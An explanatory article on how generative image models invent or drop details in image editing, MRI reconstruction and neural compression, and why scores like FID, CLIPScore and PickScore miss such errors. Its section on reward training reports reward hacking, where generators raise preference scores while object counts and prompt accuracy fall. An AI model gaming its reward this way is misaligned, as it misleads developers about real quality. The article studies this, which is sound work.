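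Starting over can also lose details that were already right. If only the no-entry sign is missing from the earlier example of a street with twenty details, a new attempt gets all the other nineteen right again just 38% of the time. Editing the existing picture avoids most of that risk if the edit leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 preserves the rest of an image better than its predecessor and that quality holds up over several rounds of edits. But one user in a forum thread, *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, reported that with reasoning switched on, ChatGPT sometimes showed an image and then replaced it with a worse edited version.

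## How models fill gaps in their input with what is typical

Some image models start from a picture instead of a prompt. They clean up a noisy scan, enlarge a small photograph, rebuild a compressed file, or convert one type of medical scan into another. These tasks have a true answer, such as the patient's actual anatomy, so fidelity means matching it.

The input often contains too little information to settle every detail. Blurred patches don't look like parts of a real photograph, so a model that aims for realism has to invent the missing details, and its best guess is whatever usually appears in such places. Suppose someone shrinks the street scene to 256 pixels across and a model enlarges it back to 1024. In the small version, the no-entry sign is 4 pixels wide and its white bar is about one pixel thick. A red smudge of that size could be a no-entry sign, a different sign or the rear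 light of a van, and the model will tend to draw whichever was most common at such spots in its training pictures. *Hallucination Score* (2025), which grades errors in enlarged photographs, includes an enlarged photograph with a distinct face that was not in the original.

### A lesion that 2% of scans show

Suppose that 2% of a model's training scans show a small lesion (an area of damaged tissue) in a particular place. A new patient has a quick, noisy scan, and the resulting data are three times as likely if the lesion is there as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the scan by this ratio:

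odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × 3 ≈ 0.061, so probability = 0.061 / 1.061 ≈ 5.8%

The scan has nearly tripled the probability of a lesion, but healthy tissue is still 16 times as likely. A program that returns the single most probable reconstruction will therefore never show the lesion for data like these. It would show the lesion only if the data favored it by more than 49 to one. A program that minimizes squared error returns the average of all possible reconstructions, in which the lesion has 5.8% of its normal contrast. A program that draws one reconstruction at random, in proportion to the probabilities, as an ideal diffusion model would, shows the lesion about one time in 17.

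Of 1,000 patients with the same data, about 58 have the lesion. The most probable reconstruction shows no lesion in any patient, so it is wrong for about 58. Random draws show about the right number of lesions, but only about 3 of them are in patients who have one. The draws miss about 54 real lesions and add about 54 false ones, nearly doubling the total number of errors.

If no training scan shows the lesion, its prior probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) warns that even a large medical dataset may lack rare abnormalities. Some researchers use this effect to find lesions. They train a model only on healthy brains, have it reconstruct a patient's scan, and compare the reconstruction with the original, since the model should replace a lesion with normal tissue. According to the review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly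 Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), this detection can become significantly worse when as little as 3% of the training scans show disease. Bayes' rule suggests why. The patient's scan shows the lesion clearly, so the evidence for it is very strong, and even a small prior may be enough for the model to reproduce it.

A lesion's size may also affect whether a model can represent it. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (2026) speculates that models trained on healthy brains can represent the cavity left by a stroke because it resembles a ventricle, one of the brain's normal fluid-filled spaces. A point-like lesion has no healthy counterpart of its size, so the models turn it into the surrounding tissue.

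### The perception–distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general limit on such tasks. Let X be the original image, Y its degraded version, and X̂ the reconstruction that an algorithm makes from Y. Distortion is the average difference Δ between X and X̂, by any measure one likes. Perceptual quality depends on how far the distribution of reconstructions, p_X̂, is from that of real images, p_X. It is plausibility judged over a whole collection of outputs. The perception–distortion function is

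P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here d is a distance between distributions, and the minimum is over all ways of producing X̂ from Y. P(D) is the smallest distance from realistic output that any algorithm can achieve while keeping its average distortion at or below D.

Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, so an algorithm already at the limit can reduce distortion only by becoming less realistic. They also prove that the curve is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as the common distances are. When distortion is already low, reducing it slightly more therefore requires a large loss of realism, and when realism is already high, improving it slightly more requires a large increase in distortion. The results apply to degradations that destroy information, so that X cannot be recovered from Y with certainty. They hold for any distortion measure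 Δ, so choosing a better one does not remove the trade-off, although it was milder in their tests for measures that capture meaning.

For squared error, they also show that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable error, because a random draw from the possible originals is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice that error. In the lesion example, if 1 stands for a lesion and 0 for none, the average estimate of 0.058 has an expected squared error of 0.058 × 0.942 ≈ 0.055, and the random draw has 0.109.

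They illustrate the other kind of estimate, the most probable one, with a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images. They added noise to samples from this set and computed the most probable original for each. As the noise rose, more of the answers were blank, although only one image in eleven in the set was. Every handwritten digit is slightly different, while all the blanks are identical, so a blank is the most common single image and, under heavy noise, the most probable original.

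The theorem allows an algorithm to be both realistic and accurate about everything that the input determines. It also allows an algorithm that is far from the limit to improve in both realism and accuracy. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold and found none in the corner where both distortion and realism would be best, but many of the programs were some way from that empty corner.

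The theorem also describes averages, so it does not show which details are reconstructed poorly. If a program erased every lesion but was otherwise perfect, its output would differ from a collection of real scans only in lacking the 2% with lesions. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, the best possible judge would correctly tell a real scan from a reconstruction 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

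### Tumors added and removed by the training mix

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early demonstration that the mix of training images can determine what a translated scan shows. They used 1,700 simulated images, half of them with tumors, to train 33 models to translate one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1-weighted). Each model used a different combination of one of three training methods and one of eleven shares of tumor images, from 0% to 100%.

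Two of the methods were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. One of them, CycleGAN, does not need matched pairs of scans. Cohen and colleagues gave it inputs that were half healthy and half diseased and varied only the mix of healthy and diseased target images. It removed tumors from patients' scans when all the targets were healthy, and added tumors to healthy brains when all the targets had them. With mixed targets, the share of translated scans that a separate classifier labeled as diseased rose with the share of diseased scans among the training targets.

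The other GAN learned from matched pairs and was steadier, though its pixel error still changed with the training mix. The third method, which minimized the difference between each pixel and the true one, was the least biased and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumors. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, and Cohen and colleagues call their tumor example a caricature, so the experiment shows a mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice. They recommended that doctors not interpret such translated images directly.

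### What recent studies of medical scans found

An MRI scanner builds an image from many measurements. Taking only a quarter of them makes the scan about four times as fast, but many different images then fit the data, and a trained network produces just one of them. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two published mistakes. One reconstruction added a fold to a brain, and another removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

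Studies with human readers are less alarming. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight expert readers examined 120 cases. They rated image quality higher at threefold acceleration than for the full scan. At sixfold, they found somewhat fewer clinically important cancers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study of this size could miss a modest real loss.

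Processing can also help readers find small lesions. *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* compared standard and enhanced images of tumors that had spread to the brain. Two readers found an average of 78% of the tumors under 5 millimeters with the enhanced images and 69% with the standard ones. These figures do not count false alarms. Enhancement probably helped here, unlike in the lesion example, because the input already contained enough evidence of the tumors and the processing removed noise that had been hiding them.

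Translation between types of scan is harder, because the input may hold no trace of what the output should show. Doctors often inject a contrast agent that makes breast tumors stand out, and some models try to predict the resulting image from a scan taken without the injection. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* reports bright regions that did not exist and tumors that lit up only in part. In one patient, the real image showed dark areas inside the tumor that suggested dead tissue, but the model left them out because they were not clearly visible in the input. *Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI for Monitoring Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy* found acceptable agreement with real images across the whole breast but weaker agreement within the lesion, which doctors need to see to judge whether the treatment is working. Agreement within the lesion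 declined further during treatment.

Expert viewers may not be able to spot such errors. *HalluGen* (2025) is a method for deliberately inserting realistic mistakes into reconstructed scans. In the altered regions, the overlap between the tissue outlines and the correct ones fell by half. But two experts shown a mix of these scans and ordinary reconstructions identified them correctly only 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

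Nobody has a good estimate of how often reconstructions in clinical use erase a lesion. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a numerical fidelity score and a reader's assessment of the same data. Among the studies of generative methods, 39% were linked to hallucination, but only 11.3% involved readers. These shares are minimums, because the reviewers took them from titles, abstracts and index terms. They found no named dataset that covers acute stroke or bleeding. Another review, *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, found no prospective study of reconstruction from raw data that showed an effect on patient outcomes.

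### Clear pictures with the wrong digits

Compression discards information to make files smaller. In an ordinary JPEG file, heavy compression leaves blocky patches that show the viewer detail has been lost. Neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress and rebuild pictures, can produce a clean image at the same file size. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) includes a photographed number that is hard to read in the JPEG version, while the neural codec HiFiC produces a crisp copy that reads 2254-7664 instead of 2264-7668.

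Hofer and Böhme call such a change a miscompression, meaning that a person would describe the detail differently before and after. They sort miscompressions by how the signal changes. "Amplitude" errors change brightness, color or contrast, as when a car's brake lights go dark or the cross vanishes from a church tower. "Geometry" errors shift, rotate or dissolve shapes, so that a French flag could pass for graffiti on the wall behind it. "Shape" errors change outlines, as when an 8 becomes a 6 or a traffic light's arrows turn into plain round lights, which would usually let drivers go in any direction. They separately mark any error that affects a symbol, because a small change to a symbol can reverse its meaning.

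The trade-off also applies to compression. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to the classical theory, which finds the lowest distortion possible for a given number of bits. In the extreme case, *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) notes, a decoder that receives no bits could still produce perfectly realistic photographs, though they would be unrelated to the original.

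For *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025), three trained people compared compressed pictures with their originals over ten months and marked 18,019 miscompressions made by six codecs. The table gives the percentage of pictures with at least one miscompression at a low setting of about 0.25 bits per pixel and a high setting of about 0.75.

| Codec | Design | Low setting | High setting |
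|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, trained on pixel error | convolutional network | 47.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperprior, trained on structural similarity | convolutional network | 53.6 | 15.2 |
| HiFiC | GAN decoder | 69.2 | 23.9 |
| STF | transformer | 62.8 | 25.7 |
| CDC | diffusion decoder | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| JPEG AI | transformer encoder | 64.5 | 16.5 |

At 0.25 bits per pixel, an area the size of the no-entry sign gets 64 bits on average, compared with 6,144 bits uncompressed. The first codec in the table has no generative part, yet almost half of its low-setting pictures contained a miscompression, so generative decoders are not the only cause of these errors. It did far better than the others at the high setting, but Hofer and Böhme could not say whether its design or its higher bit rate was responsible. Because the codecs missed the target rates by different amounts, the table can't be used to rank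 them.

The percentages would be lower for an average photo album, because Hofer and Böhme first removed more than a third of the source pictures, which lacked people, signs, buildings and other content whose meaning could change. The labelers also agreed only moderately on what to mark, with a score of 0.43 for whole pictures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Hofer (2026), in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, puts the affected areas at around 0.1% of a picture's pixels and notes that the change often can't be reliably detected from the reconstructed image alone. JPEG AI is now an official standard, so the problem could soon reach ordinary phones.

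Hofer and Böhme (2026), in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, tested how people interpret these errors, called miscompressions. They showed 115 computer science students pairs of images, each with an original and a version that had supposedly traveled through social media. In one pair, a "No Cars" sign had come to resemble a "No Photography" sign. The comparison images were mostly JPEGs and neurally compressed pictures without a miscompression. On a six-point scale, the students rated miscompressed images about one point more likely than the comparison images both to cause misunderstandings and to have been deliberately edited. With JPEGs, they tended to blame distortion instead. Hofer and Böhme chose the examples by hand, so the averages depend on their selection, but the results suggest that someone who compares the two versions of a sign could wrongly accuse the sender of tampering.

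### Checking against the measured data

An obvious safeguard for a medical scan is to check the reconstruction against what the scanner measured. If A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements y, the check requires

A · x̂ ≈ y

This check catches a reconstruction that contradicts the data. But because the scanner skipped some measurements, there are patterns v for which A · v = 0, and adding one of them to the image doesn't change the result of the check. If a lesion consists of such patterns, the check can't detect that the reconstruction has invented it or left it out.

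*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates the problem with pairs of MRI scans. The researchers pasted a detail from one scan into another in a way that barely changed the measurements. The network's reconstructions of the original and altered scans looked alike, so the pasted detail was lost. In one example, a mass did leave a noticeable trace in the measurements, and a consistency check can help with such details. With faster scans, more details leave too little trace for such a check to help.

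### Showing several reconstructions

A program can also produce several reconstructions to show the range of images that fit the data. In the lesion example, three randomly drawn reconstructions include at least one with the lesion 16% of the time, and it takes 12 draws to raise that chance above 50%. The draws depend only on the data, so the lesion appears just as often for a healthy patient as for one who has the lesion, if their data are the same. A lesion in one draw out of 12 therefore means only that the scan has not ruled it out, which may still be a good reason for a doctor to look again.

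Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, note that in practice diffusion models rarely produce the less likely reconstructions, and that one sample can take several minutes. Their method searches for alternatives directly. A detection network proposes regions that could contain an abnormality, or a doctor marks one with a box. The program then changes those regions to create versions of the image that differ as much as possible in the features the network uses to recognize abnormalities. It limits the total change and restores the measured data, so every version still fits the scan. This takes about three seconds per image.

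On knee scans, sets of three such versions revealed more of the true abnormalities than three ordinary reconstructions did, for all three reconstruction methods tested. Average precision, which falls when false detections increase, was similar or better. A second detection network, rather than radiologists, judged the images, and the test covered only the ten most common kinds of abnormality, so it provides little evidence about rare ones. The versions are also not random draws, so a tear appearing in one of the three doesn't mean it has a one-in-three chance of being real.

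### Protecting the regions that matter

Compression has an advantage over medical scanning, because the original still exists when the computer makes the file. The computer can rebuild the picture from the compressed file, compare it with the original, and use more bits wherever the meaning has changed. Hofer and Böhme proposed this kind of safeguard in 2024. JPEG AI can already assign more bits to chosen regions, and in 2025 they suggested studying whether this feature prevents miscompressions.

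Finding the regions is difficult. Text recognition software can detect a changed digit. For other details, Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe pictures before and after compression. Its second description correctly left out a church tower's cross that compression had removed, but its description of a watch did not change even though the lit display had gone dark. *TextBoost* (2026) aims only to preserve small text, and avoids generative decoders because their randomness harms fine detail. This does not protect a badge or a no-entry sign unless someone builds a detector for those too.

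A faster MRI scan has no original to compare with, and better software cannot supply one. *Hallucinations in medical devices* points out that regularization, the general technique of steering a reconstruction toward expected features, can make images easier for people to interpret but adds no information. If several reconstructions disagree about a spot, settling the question requires more measurements, which use up some of the time the faster scan saved.

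## Why common quality scores miss small errors, and what happens when models are trained on them

Developers can't check every generated picture for missing signs, so they compare image generators with automatic scores. Many also train their generators to raise those scores. If an error hardly changes a score, testing can miss it, and training on the score does little to correct it.

### Comparing two collections of pictures

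To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the score behind many comparisons in earlier sections, a program shrinks every picture in the real and generated sets to 299 by 299 pixels. It passes each one through Inception, an older image-recognition network, which turns it into 2,048 numbers called features. For each set, the program then computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

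FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the table.

At 299 pixels, the no-entry sign is less than 5 pixels wide. Averaging over the whole set shrinks its influence further. Suppose one real street in ten has a sign, and a sign shifts a picture's features by δ. If a generator leaves out every sign, the two means differ by only 0.1δ, so their squared difference is 0.01‖δ‖². The second term also changes very little, as long as δ is small compared with the ordinary variation between street scenes.

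FID also ignores the prompt. A generator could draw signs in one street in ten, as in real photographs, but never in the streets where users asked for them, and its FID would stay the same. FID can even get worse when errors decline, as it did when Fu and colleagues reduced the number of wrong finger counts.

Computing a Fréchet distance on crops around the small objects does not solve the problem, because it needs many samples and features that roughly follow a bell curve. Jeong and colleagues had too few tiny crops per class, so they instead measured how far each generated crop was from its 25 nearest real crops of the same class.

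### Scoring a picture at 224 pixels

CLIPScore does use the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. If I is the picture's vector and T is the prompt's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CLIPScore = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

Some versions multiply this by a constant. The version in *TOGBench* shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels wide. In a 1024-pixel street scene, each patch covers 64 by 64 original pixels, so the no-entry sign fills a sixteenth of a patch. The network then reduces all 256 patches to a single vector.

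PickScore predicts which picture a person would choose. According to *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), it uses a larger CLIP network and learned from more than 500,000 human choices. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes how the developers collected them: users of a web application wrote their own prompts, saw two pictures for each, and picked one or declared a tie. Models of this kind give each picture a score s, and training fits the scores to the formula

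P(a person prefers picture 1) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

The predictions are only moderately accurate. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its newer preference model matched the human choice in 76.9% of pairs on its own test set. PickScore matched about 60%, and guessing would match 50%. *HPSv3++* (2026) trains its model on separate human choices about looks and about following the prompt, but the model matched 70.5% of choices on PickScore's test set, slightly fewer than its predecessor's 72.8%.

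Higher resolution would not fully solve the problem, because human choices may depend only weakly on small details. Suppose two street scenes are equally attractive, but one lacks the requested sign. One person in ten notices and picks the correct picture, and the others choose at random. The correct picture then wins 55% of the time, which the formula converts to a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If warm evening light wins 80% of comparisons, its advantage is ln 4 = 1.39, about seven times as large. A preference model that fitted these choices perfectly would still score a street with warm light and no sign above one with the sign but without the light.

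### What the scores missed in aerial pictures

The *TOGBench* experiments show this with real generators. The table repeats the detectability scores from the section on the training loss and adds the two whole-picture scores.

| Method | Detectability | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only, no layout | 7.6 | 0.2604 | 23.151 |
| Baseline with layout | 72.2 | 0.2592 | 22.174 |
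| Double resolution | 75.4 | 0.2444 | 21.169 |
| Attention gains | 80.1 | 0.2528 | 21.732 |
| Weight of 3 on boxes | 81.1 | 0.2595 | 22.169 |
| Weight and attention gains | 85.3 | 0.2539 | 21.857 |

The weighted loss raised detectability by 9 points, while the changes in CLIPScore (+0.0003) and PickScore (−0.005) were smaller than the variation between random seeds. Jeong and colleagues explain that both scores process images at 224 pixels, where objects originally 8 to 16 pixels wide are too small to resolve. Resizing their 800-pixel pictures shrinks such objects to between 2 and 4.5 pixels.

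A developer relying on PickScore would choose the baseline over the combined method, even though the combined method produces objects that are far easier to detect. Jeong and colleagues report the two scores only to check that their changes did not damage the scene.

The generator that received only a text prompt scored highest on both CLIPScore and PickScore, with a detectability of 7.6. But this is not a fair test of omission, because the generator was not told where the objects belonged, so a well-drawn ship in the wrong place counted as missing.

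### Asking questions about the picture

Another type of score checks the requested details one at a time. *TIFA* (2023) introduced a test set of 4,000 prompts with 25,000 questions and answers prepared in advance. A vision model answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the prepared ones. For the street scene, one question could be whether there is a no-entry sign.

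The wording of the questions matters. Hayes and colleagues ask a vision-language model an open question, such as how many dogs are in the picture, and a separate language model compares the answer with the prompt. VQAScore, an earlier method, asks a single question, whether the image matches the whole prompt, and uses the probability of a match as the score. Hayes and colleagues found that VQAScore was generally high and was poor at identifying the tasks that generators usually fail.

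GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, splits each prompt into between three and ten facts, as Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, describe. One prompt asks for three pink cows, with five striped monkeys in front of them and four clocks to the right. For each fact k, the score is

s_k = Σ P(v | x, q_k)

where x is the picture, q_k is the question, and the sum runs over the accepted answers v, such as "five" and "5". The probabilities give partial credit when the vision model is unsure.

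Such scores can register a missing sign, but averaging reduces its effect on the score. In a prompt with twenty details, the no-entry sign counts for 5% of the total, the same as the color of a parked car. A question also helps only if the vision model answers it correctly. The next section covers scores that weight errors by their consequences.

### Training on a preference score

A generator can also train on a score directly. In this use the score is called a reward, and a preference reward is one that comes from a model such as PickScore. The method in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, works in four steps:

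1. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, with a little fresh noise at each step so that the pictures vary.
2. The reward model scores each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward R_i and divides by the spread:

   A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation)

4. Training makes the denoising steps behind pictures with a positive A_i more likely, and the steps behind the others less likely.

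As *CANDOR* (2026) points out, a reward therefore matters only through how it compares pictures made from the same prompt. Suppose a fraction q of the street scenes in a group have the no-entry sign. In an idealized version of this training, q changes at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q) · (average reward with the sign − average reward without it)

If the reward model does not detect the sign, pictures with and without it score about the same, and training leaves the sign to chance. If streets without a sign score higher because they look slightly tidier, training gradually removes signs. Even an ideal reward cannot reinforce the sign if no picture in the group contains it. If the generator draws the sign in one attempt out of twenty, 44% of groups of 16, the size that Yu and Lu use, will contain no sign.

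Preference rewards also give strong generators little information about correctness. Yu and Lu scored 307,772 pictures from four recent open models with both PickScore and GenEval 2. PickScore's standard deviation was under 5% of its average for every model, while GenEval 2's was between 18% and 23%. For two pictures made from the same prompt, the scores agreed on which was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time.

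### Whether better looks come at the cost of details

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small token-by-token image generator, with several different rewards. Training on HPS, a preference model, raised the scores for looks, but the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt clearly fell. The pictures also became more colorful and less realistic. When the reward was an object detector, object scores rose and looks got worse.

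All the rewards Hong and colleagues tried left deformities such as duplicated limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt and with a visible flaw in only one picture. HPS gave the flawed picture the higher score in 94 pairs, barely better than chance. A model of aesthetic quality scored the flawed picture higher in 118 pairs, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143.

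*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports similar behavior in a generator trained with HPSv3. The reward favored bright lighting, high contrast and prominent people, and one example image received a high reward even though it missed details in its prompt.

Yu and Lu provide the clearest numbers on counting. They trained two strong open generators with Flow-GRPO, once with a preference reward and once with a total score from GenEval 2's questions as the reward. Their method, CAST, gives a separate reward for each fact and applies it mainly to the part of the picture that shows evidence for that fact. Both columns are scores out of 100.

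| Generator | Reward | Counting | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | none | 66.15 | 52.84 |
| | preference | 64.18 | 53.34 |
| | questions, one total | 68.39 | 52.73 |
| | questions, one reward per fact | 70.85 | 53.44 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | none | 67.14 | 50.68 |
| | preference | 67.15 | 50.11 |
| | questions, one total | 70.48 | 50.70 |
| | questions, one reward per fact | 72.35 | 51.32 |

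Training with the preference reward slightly improved FLUX.2 dev's overall quality but made its counting slightly worse. Qwen-Image-2512's counting did not improve, and its quality fell slightly. The drop in FLUX.2 dev's counting is larger than the variation between generation seeds, but it comes from a single training run, so it could partly be due to chance in training.

Some evidence points the other way. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) reports that training on PickScore raised accuracy on 200 GenEval prompts from 63.3% to 69.0% with its own method and to 70.8% with another. Training on HPSv2.1 raised it to 67.4%. Hong and colleagues' results are also mixed, since their HPS-trained generator's score for consistency with the prompt rose from 0.24 to 0.30 on WISE, a different benchmark.

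People do care whether the main objects are there, so their choices carry some information about whether an image follows the prompt. Preference training can probably fix large omissions in a generator that makes many of them, but it helps less when the remaining errors are small or hard to notice. This would explain why PickScore training helped on GenEval but did not improve counting in the two stronger models. It does not explain why Janus-Pro-1B, a weak generator, lost accuracy when trained with HPS, so the method and length of training must matter too.

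### Rewards that count objects or read text

A reward can also measure correctness directly. Liu and colleagues used two simple formulas to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For counting, an object detector finds N_gen objects when the prompt asked for N_ref, and the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

For text, a recognition program reads the picture. N_e is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the result, and N_ref is the length of the requested text:

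r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

After training, the GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and its counting part from 50% to 95%. Text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The improvement in counting partly carried over to larger numbers. A version trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, compared with 13% before training. On a separate benchmark with different kinds of objects, the score for numbers rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

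These gains came with signs of reward gaming unless training included a penalty for moving away from the original generator, based on the squared difference between the old and new velocity estimates. Without the penalty, GenEval still reached 95%, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. When the reward was PickScore, leaving out the penalty did not hurt the quality scores, but different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures.

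Later methods have mostly made this training faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a best GenEval score of 97%, from TempFlow-GRPO, after 3,800 training steps instead of 5,600. GenEval scores can't rise much further, which is one reason to use a harder test. On GenEval 2, much newer generators still score around 70 on counting.

CAST's gain over a single total score seems to depend on matching each fact to the right region. FLUX.2 dev scored 86.0 overall on GenEval 2 with the correct maps and 84.5 with one total score. When Yu and Lu shuffled the maps, so that the reward for one fact acted on the region for another, it scored 85.0. However, the same vision model supplied the training reward and graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model accepts.

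Even a reward based on the text in an image gives most of the credit to a serious error. If a medicine box should say "2.5 mg" and the picture says "25 mg", one of the six characters is missing, so the reward is 0.83. The harmless misspelling "quesstion" scores 0.88. The 92% text accuracy is an average of scores from the same formula, so it is not the share of signs that are entirely correct.

The tests also used large elements. A typical GenEval prompt describes a photo of four giraffes, and in every text prompt a sign is the subject of the picture. Training can teach a generator to count and spell when the reward measures those skills, but these tests did not check whether it would restore a sign 16 pixels wide.

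### How well automatic judges detect small errors

Question-based scores and rewards rely on vision-language models as judges. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models by planting errors in good pictures. They generated pictures for 750 prompts and used an editing model to add one error at a time, such as an extra chair or a shop sign that reads "COEFEE". People then checked that each error was subtle but real.

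When an AI judge scored one picture at a time with no further guidance, it often gave the damaged picture the same score as the original. This happened in 46% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54% with GPT-5.4, 53% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% with Qwen3.5. Separate criteria and a grading guide lowered the range to 32–48%. Judges did better when they had both pictures side by side and a list of criteria, but they still failed to pick the undamaged one in 18–26% of cases.

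Khan and colleagues also included edits that should not affect the score, because the picture still matched its prompt. Gemini's plain score changed for 45% of these harmless edits and 54% of the damaging ones, so a changed score is weak evidence of an error. More reasoning did not reliably help, and judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

*SalArt-VQA* tests whether judges can find obvious visual flaws, such as a mangled hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a flaw in 99% of the flawed pictures, but also in half of the ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 made no false reports but found only 5% of the flaws. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best balance, finding 83% of the flaws and making false reports on 7% of the photographs. Models could also detect a flaw without understanding it. The best model identified, located and described the flaw correctly in only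 53% of the pictures, while human raters did so in all of them.

Both tests used models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer judges may do better. But the flaws in *SalArt-VQA* are large enough for people to notice at once, and smaller ones would presumably be harder to find. The test also covers only visible defects, so it does not measure how well judges notice a missing no-entry sign. For fine details, Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review or a test designed for the specific task.

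## How to weight errors by their consequences

A prompt describes a street scene with 20 elements, one of which is a stop sign. Generator A draws everything except the sign. Generator B draws the sign but leaves out four minor elements, such as a flowerpot and a litter bin. If every element counts the same, A scores 19/20 = 95% and B scores 16/20 = 80%, although B's picture would be more useful to a learner driver.

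Severity weights can change this result. Let c_i be 1 if the picture has element i right and 0 if not, and let w_i be the weight of that element. The weighted score is

S = Σ w_i · c_i / Σ w_i

With a weight of 10 for the stop sign and 1 for each of the other 19 elements, the weights add up to 29. A scores 19/29 = 66% and B scores 25/29 = 86%, so B now ranks above A.

The weight of 10 is a judgment, but the reversal does not depend on that exact value. If the sign has weight w, A scores 19/(19 + w) and B scores (15 + w)/(19 + w), so B wins whenever w is above 4, meaning that the sign matters more than the four trivial items together.

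Mild weights may not change the ranking. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grade long written answers by having a language model split a reference answer into scoring points, each critical (weight 3), moderate (2) or minor (1). An answer earns full, half or no credit for each point. They chose three levels partly because research on school grading found that such scales balance sensitivity with ease of interpretation. On their scale, the stop sign would have a weight of 3, and A would still lead B, 86% to 82%.

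Yu and colleagues also keep a separate score for contradictions, using the same weights. If their method were applied to pictures, a missing stop sign and a stop sign replaced by a speed limit sign would both lose credit, but only the replacement would count as a contradiction. On all ten tasks they tried, their weighted score agreed with rankings of the answers better than an unweighted checklist did. However, GPT-4o made those rankings. The checklist also did not use the reference answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

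### Severity points for translations and misread text

Giving each element a single weight makes all errors in that element count equally. But if the correct dose is 2.5 mg, a medicine box that reads "2.5 mq" is merely ugly, while one that reads "25 mg" could poison someone. Many evaluations of text therefore grade the severity of each error after it occurs.

In translation, the best-known scheme for weighting errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each faulty stretch of a translation, label its type and weight it by severity (summarized in Nguyen and Zang, 2026, *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*). For example, if a minor error counts for 1 point and a major one for 5, a leaflet with three clumsy phrases gets 3 penalty points, while a leaflet whose only fault is a missing "not" in "do not take with alcohol" gets 5.

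Nguyen and Zang apply the idea to text recognition, where software turns a picture of text into characters. The usual measure is the character error rate (CER), the number of single-character edits q needed to correct the output, divided by the length m of the true text. They replace the count with a sum of severities s_i between 0 and 1:

CER = q / m

semCER = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_q) / m

One example in the paper is a line of 35 characters with six edits, so its CER is 6/35 = 0.171. The edits' severities add up to 1.90, which gives a semCER of 0.054. A wrong capital letter and an extra space have zero severity, and most of the 1.90 comes from a single wrong word.

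A language model assigns each error's severity. It reads the whole line with one edit marked and rates, from 0 to 1, how hard the mistake would be for a reader to notice and correct. Cosmetic changes get 0, and an error that reads perfectly but is false gets 1 because, like a missing stop sign, it leaves no trace. Any reader can correct "strategicallv", but misreading an agency's initials, "AGFD", as "ACFD" changes which organization the text refers to without looking wrong.

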